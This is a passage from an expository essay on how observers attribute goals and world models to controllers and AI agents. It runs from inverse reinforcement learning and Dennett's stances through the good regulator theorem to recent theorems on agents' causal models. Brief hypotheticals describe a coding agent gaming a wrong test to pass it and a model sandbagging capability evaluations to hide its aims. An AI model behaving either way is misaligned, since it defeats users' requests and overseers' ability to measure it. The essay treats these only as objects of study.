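In machine learning, the same problem is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches an agent and infers its reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero in every state fits any behaviour, since it makes all actions equally good. (In the example above, this is q = r = 0.) *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together reward functions that a given kind of data can't distinguish, and points out that the harm from this ambiguity depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Someone who only wants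 to compute an optimal policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

That tolerance disappears when the environment changes. If the system becomes dx/dt = 2x + u, so that deviations grow twice as fast, a controller that minimises 3x² + u² should raise its gain from 3 to about 4.65, while one that minimises (u + 3x)² should keep its gain at 3. The two objectives were indistinguishable in the old system but predict different behaviour in the new one. This suggests that a goal should do more than fit the data. It should predict behaviour in circumstances other than those that suggested it, or at least be a shorter description than the behaviour itself.

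### When a goal is the better description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps us predict what the system will do. He distinguished three strategies for prediction. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, decide what it believes and wants, and predict that it will act accordingly.

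Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newtonian physics gives directly. Dennett considered a thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The paper contrasts it with the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game go. Like the thermostat, the network is reactive, since it responds to a position without searching ahead. But a mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of weights, while the goal description, "it wants to win", takes a few words.

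A coding agent is like AlphaGo by this criterion. Someone who knows only that the agent is trying to repair a program can guess that it will read the error message first, but nobody can predict its next command by multiplying out its weights by hand.

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system, without reference to beliefs or wants, as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points into a small target set, even if perturbed on the way. The thermostat and the room together qualify. So does a coding agent together with its files, if it reaches passing tests from many different bugs and recovers when a colleague breaks something halfway through. The definition applies to the whole system, so there is no need to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. But the marble in its bowl and the unheated room also qualify. And the definition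 takes the target to be wherever the system ends up, which for the proportional controller is 18 degrees rather than the set point of 20, which it never reaches.

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. Their program compares two kinds of explanation for how a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a *device*, it follows a reaction table, which gives its next move based on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. If it is an *agent*, it is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. The program starts with equal odds for both kinds and updates them with Bayes' rule. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability that each explanation assigned to the observed path, so lower is better.

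| What the triangle does | Score as device | Score as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon by a detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path's gap of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The detour took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the triangle still counted as an agent because that balloon is hard to reach by reflex. The reaction table explains the wall-follower's path far better than any of the four balloons does, although one could easily say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls. The program classifies the switching triangle as an agent only if it allows goals to change along the way. Otherwise, the triangle's agent score is 92.1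 and the program classifies it as a device.

The verdict also depends on how the observer penalizes complexity. If only description length counts, the agent explanation can have only a limited advantage, because any agent can be described as a device containing a planner, which adds a fixed length. If computing time also counts, everything may look like an agent, because the agent explanation's planning time is left out. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing agent explanations to compensate. They call the result a subjective probability, which seems right. The table considers only four goals, so "agent" there means only that the system appears to be heading for a balloon.

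### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) proposes a stricter test. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. The reasoning is that someone who acts to produce an effect will stop when the action no longer produces it.

If a thermostat's heater is swapped for a cooler, the thermostat fails the test: the room gets colder, the error grows, and the thermostat runs the cooler harder. The engineer who wired it would pass, because they would have reversed the wiring if the machine had been a cooler. If we count the engineer's design work as part of the system, the thermostat and the engineer pass together.

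A language model agent can sometimes pass the test on its own. Suppose someone swaps two of its tools, so that the command labelled "restore" deletes a file and "delete" restores it. An agent that notices the missing file and starts using the other command has adapted to the new effects. An agent that keeps typing "restore" because of its label has not, but its training might still have produced a different habit if the tools had worked the other way round during training. In that case, training has the same role as the engineer, and the goal belongs to the combination of training and model rather than to the model alone.

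The test needs a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and which of them affect which. Someone must also label some variables as *mechanisms*, the rules by which the others behave. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that nobody has defined when a variable counts as a mechanism. They give two descriptions of a mouse moving towards cheese, one with mechanism variables and one without. The causal structure is essentially the same in both, but the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent only in the first. They also object that the test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas Dennett's criterion suggests that goal-directedness is a matter of degree.

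### Putting a number on goal-directedness

The alternative that MacDermott and colleagues offer is a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The goal is a *utility function*, a numerical score of outcomes. To avoid assuming perfect competence, the observer considers a whole range of imperfect pursuers. Each picks an action d with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d), and β measures how reliably it picks the better action. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

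the highest average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken), over all values of β, minus ln(1/n)

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese to the left or to the right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting pursuer has β = ln 2 and also gets the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting with a coin flip gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

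A system's behavior can give more evidence of its goal in a larger problem. In a grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for reaching a single goal square, and it scored 37.8 against its own reward. When they widened the goal to two squares, the best policy's score fell to 21.4. Many policies reach a large target by accident, so reaching one is weaker evidence of a system's goal.

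This measure can avoid the empty objective. If the observer may score a system on its own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with the cost (u + kx)². MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer choose *target variables* that exclude the actions, such as the position of the mouse or the temperature of the room. A system also scores zero on anything it can't affect. A thermostat that switches a heater on below 20 degrees and off above it scores 0.69 per decision for keeping the room near 20, and 0 for keeping the street near 20.

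The score's weakness is that it covers only the situations that actually arise. During a week so cold that the heater can't bring the room to 20, a working thermostat leaves the heater on all the time. A broken thermostat with its switch stuck on does the same, so it gets the same score for the same goal. Only the working one would turn the heater off on a warm afternoon. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest scoring a system under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do. Even without interventions, their method needs more than a recording of the system, because the observer has to try out other policies in the same environment.

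They draw two practical conclusions for language models. We would learn little from scoring a model on the text it outputs, since the text is its action. And for a system that takes instructions, the target variables have to include the instruction. Half of a coding agent's users might ask it to make a test pass, while the other half ask for a change that makes the test fail, as programmers do to reproduce a bug. If the agent always complies, each result occurs half the time. It would score 0 on test results alone, but the full 0.69 on requests and results together.

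### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

To use any of these methods, the observer must first choose a class of costs, a prior, or a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a commitment made in advance, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

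Their main example is a thermostat. We could draw its boundary in several places. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in the causal model, and Kenton and colleagues say that their own test is relative to this choice. Even a broken thermostat whose output never varies fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a reward that is always zero fits any behavior. Whether the thermostat adapts depends on whether we look at its heating, which changes with the temperature, or its rule, which never changes.

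Whether a coding agent contains its goal depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent. If the boundary encloses only the language model, the user's request is outside it, an input like any other text. If it also encloses the surrounding software, which stores the request and inserts it into every round, the request is inside, much like a set point. If it encloses the user as well, the goal belongs to the user and the agent together.

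Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof is still to come. The argument is persuasive within its limits, but calling the choice of frame arbitrary, as they do, seems too strong. If an observer considers only costs that penalise deviation and effort, no such cost makes a gain of 1.5 optimal, and everyone who adopts the frame has to agree. Frames also differ in how well they predict, and Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose among them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But the observer who expects a gain of 4.65 in the changed system and the one who expects 3 can run the experiment to find out which of them is wrong.

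### Looking for the goal of a language model agent

A language model agent's "goal" can mean the request in its prompt, whatever its weights incline it to do, or the reward its developers used in training. The request is the easiest to study, because anyone can change it and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Once training ends, the reward influences the agent only through the weights.

The three can agree for a long time. Suppose developers rewarded a model for passing tests, and a user now asks it to fix a bug. As long as actually fixing the bug is the easiest way to pass the tests, "do what the user asked" and "make the tests pass" predict the same edits. They predict different edits when a test is wrong and a correct fix would fail it. An agent that reports the bad test is following the request, while one that changes the program to pass it is doing what training would have rewarded.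 Either result is evidence about the weights, though a single case could be an accident, and the agent may behave differently in other settings. As in the experiment with the faster-growing system, the test is to compare what two objectives that fit the same past behavior predict in a new situation.

Recent measurements on language models mostly start from a goal that someone has given the model. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. A model may fail a task because it is unwilling or because it is unable. To separate the two, the evaluation tests the relevant abilities on subtasks, infers how well the model could do on the full task, and compares that with what it does. The tasks require gathering information, mental effort and carrying out plans. In one illustration,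 a goal-directed model takes many measurements to get an accurate estimate. A model that takes only one, though it can measure and average, isn't fully using its abilities.

This avoids one of the problems with behavioural scores, because a weak model can score higher than a strong one if it uses more of the capability it has. In the heated room, it would distinguish a thermostat with a weak heater from one that leaves a good heater idle. However, it doesn't discover goals. A model that held back because it was pursuing something else would get a low score, which wouldn't reveal what it was pursuing. The method also relies on the subtasks showing what the model can do. If the model holds back on those too, the method underestimates its capability and overestimates its goal-directedness.

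*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. It compares an agent's actions with those of an optimal policy for a candidate goal, then alters the environment in controlled ways to see whether the goal-directed behaviour carries over. Some environments contain several goals, including *instrumental* ones, which matter only as steps towards something else. To examine the model's internals, it uses *probes*, simple models trained to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that anyone who understood the algorithm a network had learned might work out which variables it pursues, and that the answer would hold up better in unfamiliar situations than a score fitted to familiar ones. However, they judged behavioural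 methods more tractable at the time.

A probe can show that a network contains information about a target, but the network may not act on that information. To find out whether the information works as a goal, a researcher would have to change it while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the agent pursues the new target, as a room's temperature moves to a new setting when someone turns the thermostat dial.

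## Must a good controller contain a model of what it controls?

The integral term in the heated room's controller is 1.0 on a 10-degree day and 1.5 on a 5-degree day, so anyone who read it could work out the outdoor temperature. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove that this is no coincidence, because a controller that does its job well must contain a model of what it controls. How much they have proved depends on how they define a model.

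### The good regulator theorem

The boldest version of the claim is the title of a paper by Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. "Regulator" is their word for a controller. Engineers had regarded model-building as one option among several, but Conant and Ashby thought their theorem proved it was necessary. They also thought neurophysiologists could learn from the theorem what the brain must do to keep an organism alive.

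In their setup, an event S happens in the system, the regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The events have fixed probabilities. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the *entropy* of Z:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 bits when three outcomes are equally likely.

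Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that reaches the minimum gives exactly one response to each value of S, so R is a function of S. They call such a regulator a model because a mapping turns the system's behaviour into the regulator's.

Suppose S is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the regulator can respond with 0, 1 or 2, and the outcome is the remainder when S + R is divided by 3:

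| | R = 0 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| S = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that always responds with 0 leaves all three outcomes equally likely. To get outcome 0 every time, a regulator has to respond to S = 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 2 and 1 respectively. Anyone who sees the response can then tell what S was.

The proof shows that any regulator that lets one value of S lead to two different outcomes can be improved. Suppose a regulator responds correctly to S = 0 and S = 2, but tosses a coin between 2 and 0 when S = 1. Outcome 0 then has probability 5/6 and outcome 1 has probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from one outcome to another that is at least as likely always lowers the entropy, so the regulator does better if it always responds to S = 1 with 2. The same step improves any other regulator of this kind, so an optimal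 regulator leads from each S to a single outcome. If several responses to the same S produce that outcome, we can keep one and drop the rest without changing the entropy, which leaves one response for each S.

### Why the theorem falls short of the title

If we add a fourth response, 3, that has the same effect as 0, the regulator can choose between 0 and 3 by coin toss when S = 0 and still get outcome 0 every time. This regulator is optimal, but its response is not a function of S. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex", so the theorem does not cover "every" good regulator.

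If the outcome depends only on R, the best regulator gives the same response every time. That response is still a function of S, but a constant one. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), Imran Thobani gives the example of a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator there, and it satisfies the theorem's definition of a model of the hole's location.

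A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding. In the table above, the responses 1, 0 and 2 always produce outcome 1, which is just as good by this measure even if the owner wanted outcome 0. Conant and Ashby first describe regulation as keeping outcomes inside a set of good ones, then openly switch to entropy for the proof. One possible defense is that keeping an outcome steady is harder than choosing where to hold it. Still, a heater that holds a room at 50 degrees would count as a good regulator even if the owner wanted the room warmer.

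The most serious problem is that the proof lets the regulator respond to S directly. Three wires from S to R could implement the table, and the regulator would not have to reconstruct anything internally.

An outdoor thermometer would put the heated room in the same position. Suppose the controller sets the heating by the rule u = 0.1 (20 − T_out). This gives the same heating that the integral term settles at, but without waiting for an error. Conant and Ashby preferred this arrangement to feedback, which they considered primitive because an error has to occur before the regulator responds. Their example is a cow, whose brain increases heat production when the blood cools. Normally, though, the skin senses cold air first, so the temperature in the brain rises without falling first. The heating rule makes the response a function of the weather, as the theorem requires, but the designer did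 the modelling, using knowledge of the room to choose the numbers 0.1 and 20.

### A repair that needs a memory

A real regulator rarely observes S directly, but receives a signal X that makes some values of S more likely than others. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth reworked the theorem for this case, replacing entropy with expected utility, the average score of the outcomes. If two signals imply the same probabilities for S, they pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It behaves as if it had used the signal to work out the probabilities of S and then chosen its response from those probabilities alone.

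Wentworth left open whether this holds for entropy, where the choices for different signals interact. A regulator could make outcome 0 certain after one signal and outcome 1 certain after another, but the overall outcome would still be uncertain. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a blog post, proves that the result does hold for entropy. It also points out that all these theorems are about behaviour, so a regulator that acts as if it calculated probabilities may contain only a lookup table.

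To reach conclusions about the inside, Wentworth added a delay. The regulator receives X but can keep only a summary of it, M. A second signal, Y, then determines which of several games the regulator is playing, and it has to respond using M and Y alone. He assumed that

- the regulator plays every game as well as X allows,
- M holds as little information as possible, and
- the games are varied enough that, whenever two signals imply different probabilities for S, at least one game has different best responses.

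Under these conditions, M is the same for two signals exactly when they imply the same probabilities for S. M has to differ when the probabilities differ, because some game then requires different responses. Otherwise, every game requires the same response to both signals, so distinguishing them would waste memory.

For example, suppose the signal shows which of three values S has, written in red or blue ink. If the only game is a bet on whether S is 0, the memory needs to record only whether S is 0. Adding a bet on whether S is 1 forces the memory to distinguish all three values. The memory never needs to record the ink colour, because no bet depends on it. If the signal is unreliable, it takes more games to make the memory record the probabilities precisely. One signal might make S = 0 60% likely and another 90% likely, and both would favour an even-money bet on 0. A bet that risks 4 to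 win 1 separates them, because it is worth taking only if S = 0 is more than 80% likely.

This comes much closer to the ordinary idea of a model, because the regulator has to hold information about the world for purposes it doesn't yet know. The limit on memory is less important. Without it, the regulator could store the whole signal, including details irrelevant to S, but it would still have to keep everything that bears on S. Optimal play is the more demanding condition. A trained neural network roughly fits the outline, since it receives the training data first, keeps a summary in its weights and gets the task later, but no real network plays every game perfectly. Theorems about agents that generalise across tasks relax that condition.

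### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more exact result in control engineering in 1976. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a controller must contain a copy of the equations that generate its disturbances and set points. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) lists these assumptions. The environment obeys linear equations that don't change over time, and the controller can stabilise it. The disturbances and set points come from a source that also obeys linear equations and produces signals that neither die away nor grow without limit. The error goes to zero for every signal this source can produce, even if the environment's parameters change slightly and nobody redesigns the controller.

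In the heated room, the disturbance is a constant outdoor temperature, which obeys a very simple equation:

T_out(next) = T_out

The integral controller's stored sum obeys another:

sum(next) = sum + error

When the error is zero, the two have the same form. This is the copy the principle requires, and it lets the controller keep adding 1.0 degree per step without any error.

A controller needs the copy because of the last assumption, that control survives small changes in the environment. The heater with an outdoor thermometer has no stored sum, yet it also holds the room at 20 in any constant weather. But suppose the insulation wears out and the room starts losing 12% of the temperature difference per step instead of 10%. When it is 10 degrees outdoors, that heater still adds 1.0 and the room sinks to 18.3. In the heater with an integral term, that term rises to 1.2 and the room returns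 to 20.

The controller copies the rule that the weather follows, which is that the outdoor temperature stays constant, but it doesn't need to record what that temperature is. If the heater ages and gives half as much heat, the integral term settles at 2.0 on a 10-degree day, and anyone still using the old conversion would conclude that it was 0 degrees outdoors. The controller doesn't contain a copy of the room either. The rate of heat loss appears nowhere in it, and Ruffini notes that the designer needs to know about the environment only to make the loop stable and well behaved. So the principle requires a model of what disturbs the room rather than of the room itself, and doesn't quite support the slogan about good regulators.

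The copy becomes more interesting when the disturbance changes. If the outdoor temperature swings around its average once a day, and each step lasts an hour, the swing w obeys

w(next) = 1.93 w − w(previous)

An integral term lags behind this 24-hour swing, so to remove the error completely, the controller must store two numbers that follow the same rule as the swing. The designer has to know the period, but feedback can find the swing's size and timing.

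An ordinary on/off thermostat contains no such copy, and a commenter on the *Generalization* post gave it as an example of a device that regulates without modelling anything. This is consistent with the principle, because the room's temperature keeps cycling around the set point, so the error never settles at zero. Ruffini reports that similar theorems for nonlinear systems need extra conditions and that no complete equivalent is generally available.

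Wonham later developed an abstract version that does not require linear equations. *The Internal Model Principle*, another explanatory post, describes it for a controller and its surroundings that change together in discrete steps. The combined system has to stay within a set of desired states. While it is there, the controller's next state depends only on its current one, because there is no error to respond to. The sequence of controller states must also identify the combined system's starting state. Under these conditions, each state the system can settle into has its own controller state, and the two change in parallel. The post suggests treating the last condition, which sounds strong, as a labelling rule under which two states count as one if the difference between them never affects the controller.

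Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, are more critical of the assumptions. They point out that a controller often has to keep reacting to noise to stay within an acceptable margin, so its next state does not depend on its current state alone. They also distinguish two conclusions. The first is that the controller models the whole system, itself included. This follows almost at once from the assumptions about staying on target and running alone, because the controller is part of the whole and is already assumed to run by itself. The second is that the controller models the source of the disturbances. This also requires each state of the source to go with exactly one settled state of the whole, an assumption they find hard to motivate. It holds for the room with one controller, but two integral controllers heating the same room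 could split the work as 0.6 and 0.4 or as 0.3 and 0.7 in the same weather.

Baltieri and colleagues' definition of a model allows trivial cases. One system models another if a mapping connects their states and applying it before a time step gives the same result as applying it after. By this definition, a clock on the wall models the combination of the clock and the room. Baltieri and colleagues call such a model trivial because the rest of the system, here the room, runs independently of it.

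### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Baltieri and colleagues also showed that an observer can invert such a mapping and interpret the result as a set of beliefs. An integral term of 1.0 then stands for the belief that it is 10 degrees outdoors. These beliefs specify what is possible but don't assign probabilities, and in this case new observations never affect them.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, extended the idea and dropped most of the assumptions. In their account, an observer first chooses a *good set*, the combined states of controller and environment that count as success. The controller is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of combined states that the system never leaves once inside (a forward-closed set).

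In one example, an on/off thermostat controls a heater that adds 2 degrees per step. After each reading, the thermostat switches the heater on if the room is below 20 and off otherwise. It is 10 degrees outdoors, and the observer counts any room temperature from 18 to 22 as good. If the heater is on and the room is between 19 and 20, the next temperature is between 20.1 and 21, so the heater goes off. If the heater is off and the room is between 20 and 21, the next temperature is between 19 and 19.9, so the heater comes back on. These combinations of heater state and room temperature form a regulating set.

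The observer can now treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 20, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 21. Suppose the heater is on and the next reading is 20.5. Someone who started with the first belief and knew how the room worked would conclude that the room is now at exactly 20.5. The thermostat's new state, "off", stands for "between 20 and 21", which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information like this, as long as they don't exclude anything that the evidence leaves open.

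Virgo and colleagues prove that a set of combined states is forward-closed exactly when the beliefs read off from it update consistently. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them in response to its sensors, and acting in ways that, according to those beliefs, keep it inside the good set. The proof covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and they say it isn't obvious how to extend it to random systems. The proof doesn't require the controller to observe everything, and it also applies to an organism that regulates its own body temperature.

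A drawback of this generality is that the beliefs depend partly on the observer. If it is 5 degrees outdoors, the thermostat still keeps the room between 18 and 22, but a room at 20 with the heater off now drops to 18.5, outside the range that "on" stood for. The observer has to reinterpret "on" as "between 18.5 and 20" and "off" as "between 20 and 20.5", even though nothing in the thermostat has changed. And if the observer counts every possible state as good, anything is a good regulator.

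Virgo and colleagues accept that the attributed model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on the evidence in a complicated way. The theorem covers both, so it doesn't show that an engineer must build a model before building a regulator. How much an interpretation tells us about a system depends on how the system's internal state varies with its surroundings, which someone has to find out separately.

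### Counting shared information

Ruffini treats the regulator R and its world W as computer programs, and measures regulation by the length of the shortest program that could produce a record of what happens. A well-regulated room's temperature record is mostly a row of 20s, so it takes a shorter program to produce than an unheated room's record, which follows every change in the weather. Ruffini calls the difference in length Δ. By his definition, a regulator contains a model if describing R and W together takes fewer bits than describing them separately, and M is the number of bits saved.

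He starts by giving each program a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of length. He then proves that, after someone has seen the regulated record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If the regulator makes the record 100 bits shorter, a pair that shares nothing has a probability of at most C × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and each shared bit doubles the limit. The result needs no linear equations or perfect control. The on/off thermostat can qualify, because its design reflects some facts about the house, such as that heating raises the temperature.

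Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with its world, but this doesn't seem to follow. Suppose a radio hisses until someone presses its off button. Pressing the button replaces a long random record with silence, so the gap Δ is huge, but "press the button" contains almost no information about the hiss. The bound still holds, because any particular hiss of 1,000 random bits is extremely improbable. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible hisses, and the bound doesn't imply that worlds with an off button are improbable as a group. Shared information may be a sensible way to define a model, but successful regulation is weaker evidence of shared information than Ruffini suggests.

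### Prediction and the Watt governor

Thobani uses the putter to argue against the good regulator theorem, and a bicycle's suspension spring to argue against the internal model principle. The disturbance is the height of the ground under the front wheel and its change from one moment to the next. The spring's state is its length and the change in that length. The length depends one-to-one on the height of the ground, so each state of the ground corresponds to a different state of the spring. Regulation counts as perfect when the bicycle is level, which happens when the ground is level, and the spring then stays the same length without further input. The spring therefore meets the abstract principle's criteria for an internal model, though few people would say that it models the terrain.

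Thobani's complaint is about the definition of a model, and the spring satisfies that definition even if it isn't regulating anything here. One could argue that it isn't, because the bicycle is level only when the ground is. Thobani proposes a stricter definition, under which a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

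His worry has less force against the controller that copies the daily temperature swing. If someone fixed its error reading at zero, its heating would still rise in the cold hours and fall in the warm ones. That pattern is a prediction, and the controller acts on it. With its error also fixed at zero, the plain integral controller would keep adding 1.0, which amounts to predicting that nothing will change. The spring makes no prediction, because the ground sets its length.

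The governor on James Watt's steam engine is a harder case for anyone who thinks that good control needs a model. Two balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens. Once the engine is running steadily, the angle of the arms does correspond to the load, because a heavier load leaves the engine slightly slower and the arms slightly lower. But this is the same leftover error that the proportional controller has in the heated room. The definitions disagree about what to make of it:

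| Result or proposal | What counts as a model | Does the Watt governor have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | A response that is a function of events | In steady running, yes, but the theorem doesn't require it, because the governor leaves avoidable variation in speed |
| Wentworth's repair | A memory that preserves the probabilities of S for later use | Not required, because the governor has one goal and responds at once |
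| Internal model principle | A copy of the equations that generate the disturbance | No, and the speed varies with the load |
| Virgo and colleagues | Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute | Yes, if the observer chooses a range of acceptable speeds that it can maintain |
| Ruffini | Information shared with the world | Probably a little, since the linkage closes the valve when the engine runs fast |
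| Thobani | Predictions that guide behaviour | None that anyone can point to |

So a controller can keep something nearly steady without a model in any demanding sense. A model becomes important for harder tasks, such as cancelling a changing disturbance exactly or preparing for goals that arrive later. Watt's governor only regulates speed, so it would be of little use to an owner who decided each day whether to hold the speed, save coal or spare the boiler. A coding agent that has to summarise a long session before it sees the user's next request is more like Wentworth's regulator than Watt's governor, because it must choose what information to keep before it knows how that information will be used.

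## Do capable learned agents contain models of the world?

Two recent theorems concern agents that can handle many environments or many goals, unlike Watt's governor, which has only one job. They show that someone who could see all of such an agent's choices could work out how its world behaves, regardless of how the agent learned to make them.

### Coping with a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that must keep making good decisions after something in its environment changes. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions.

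A sailor might use a barometer to decide whether to stay in port. The needle falls before storms, and as long as nothing changes, the sailor needs only that correlation. But suppose the sailor knows that a child has pushed the needle down on a fine day. A sailor who understands that the weather moves the needle, and not the reverse, will ignore the reading, while one who has learned only the correlation will stay in port.

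Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a network of causes and effects, with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. They allow *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. If an agent decides optimally under every mixture of these interventions, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the whole network of variables that matter to its objective, except in a few finely tuned cases.

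The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose storms come on 20% of days, and a sailor who can't see the barometer should stay in port whenever a storm is more likely than not. In a simulator, an experimenter forces a storm with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of a storm is then q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the sailor switch from sailing to staying in port at q = 0.375 can therefore calculate the 20%. If the experimenter also pushes the barometer needle down, the sailor still switches at 0.375, which shows that the needle has no effect on storms.

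A slightly suboptimal agent still reveals an approximate causal network, although weak links may be missing. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

This result has a large gap for control theory because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine how well things turn out. That is true of the sailor, who can't change the weather, but not of a heater, which changes the temperature of the room. The theorem therefore covers forecasting and diagnosis but not feedback control. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to agents that act on their environment. They also call their result a more precise version of the good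 regulator theorem, but that seems premature because the theorem doesn't yet cover regulators.

### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result for settings in which the agent's actions affect the environment. The agent is given different goals in the same environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The paper defines a *world model* as an estimate of all these probabilities with bounded error.

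The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal may require an agent to achieve several of these in order, and their number is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The competence assumption is that, for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. They assume nothing about the agent's training or architecture, except that it doesn't choose at random.

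To see how they recover a probability, suppose a gas heater's igniter lights the burner 30% of the time. The observer sets the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then try the igniter ten times from cold and have it light at most k times, or
- press the right button, then try the igniter ten times from cold and have it light more than k times.

The agent can't influence the igniter, so its only real decision is which button to press, which amounts to betting on how often the igniter will light. The observer starts with k = 0 and raises k until the agent switches from right to left. The chance of at most two lightings in ten is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a perfect agent switches at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at 2, 3 or 4, because it may take the worse option whenever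 that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one.

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. The theorem says that the estimate differs from the true probability P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the igniter, with P = 0.3, this gives:

| Depth n | Attempts | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
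| 21 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| 10,001 | 5,000 | 0.0068 | 0.0092 | 0.020 |

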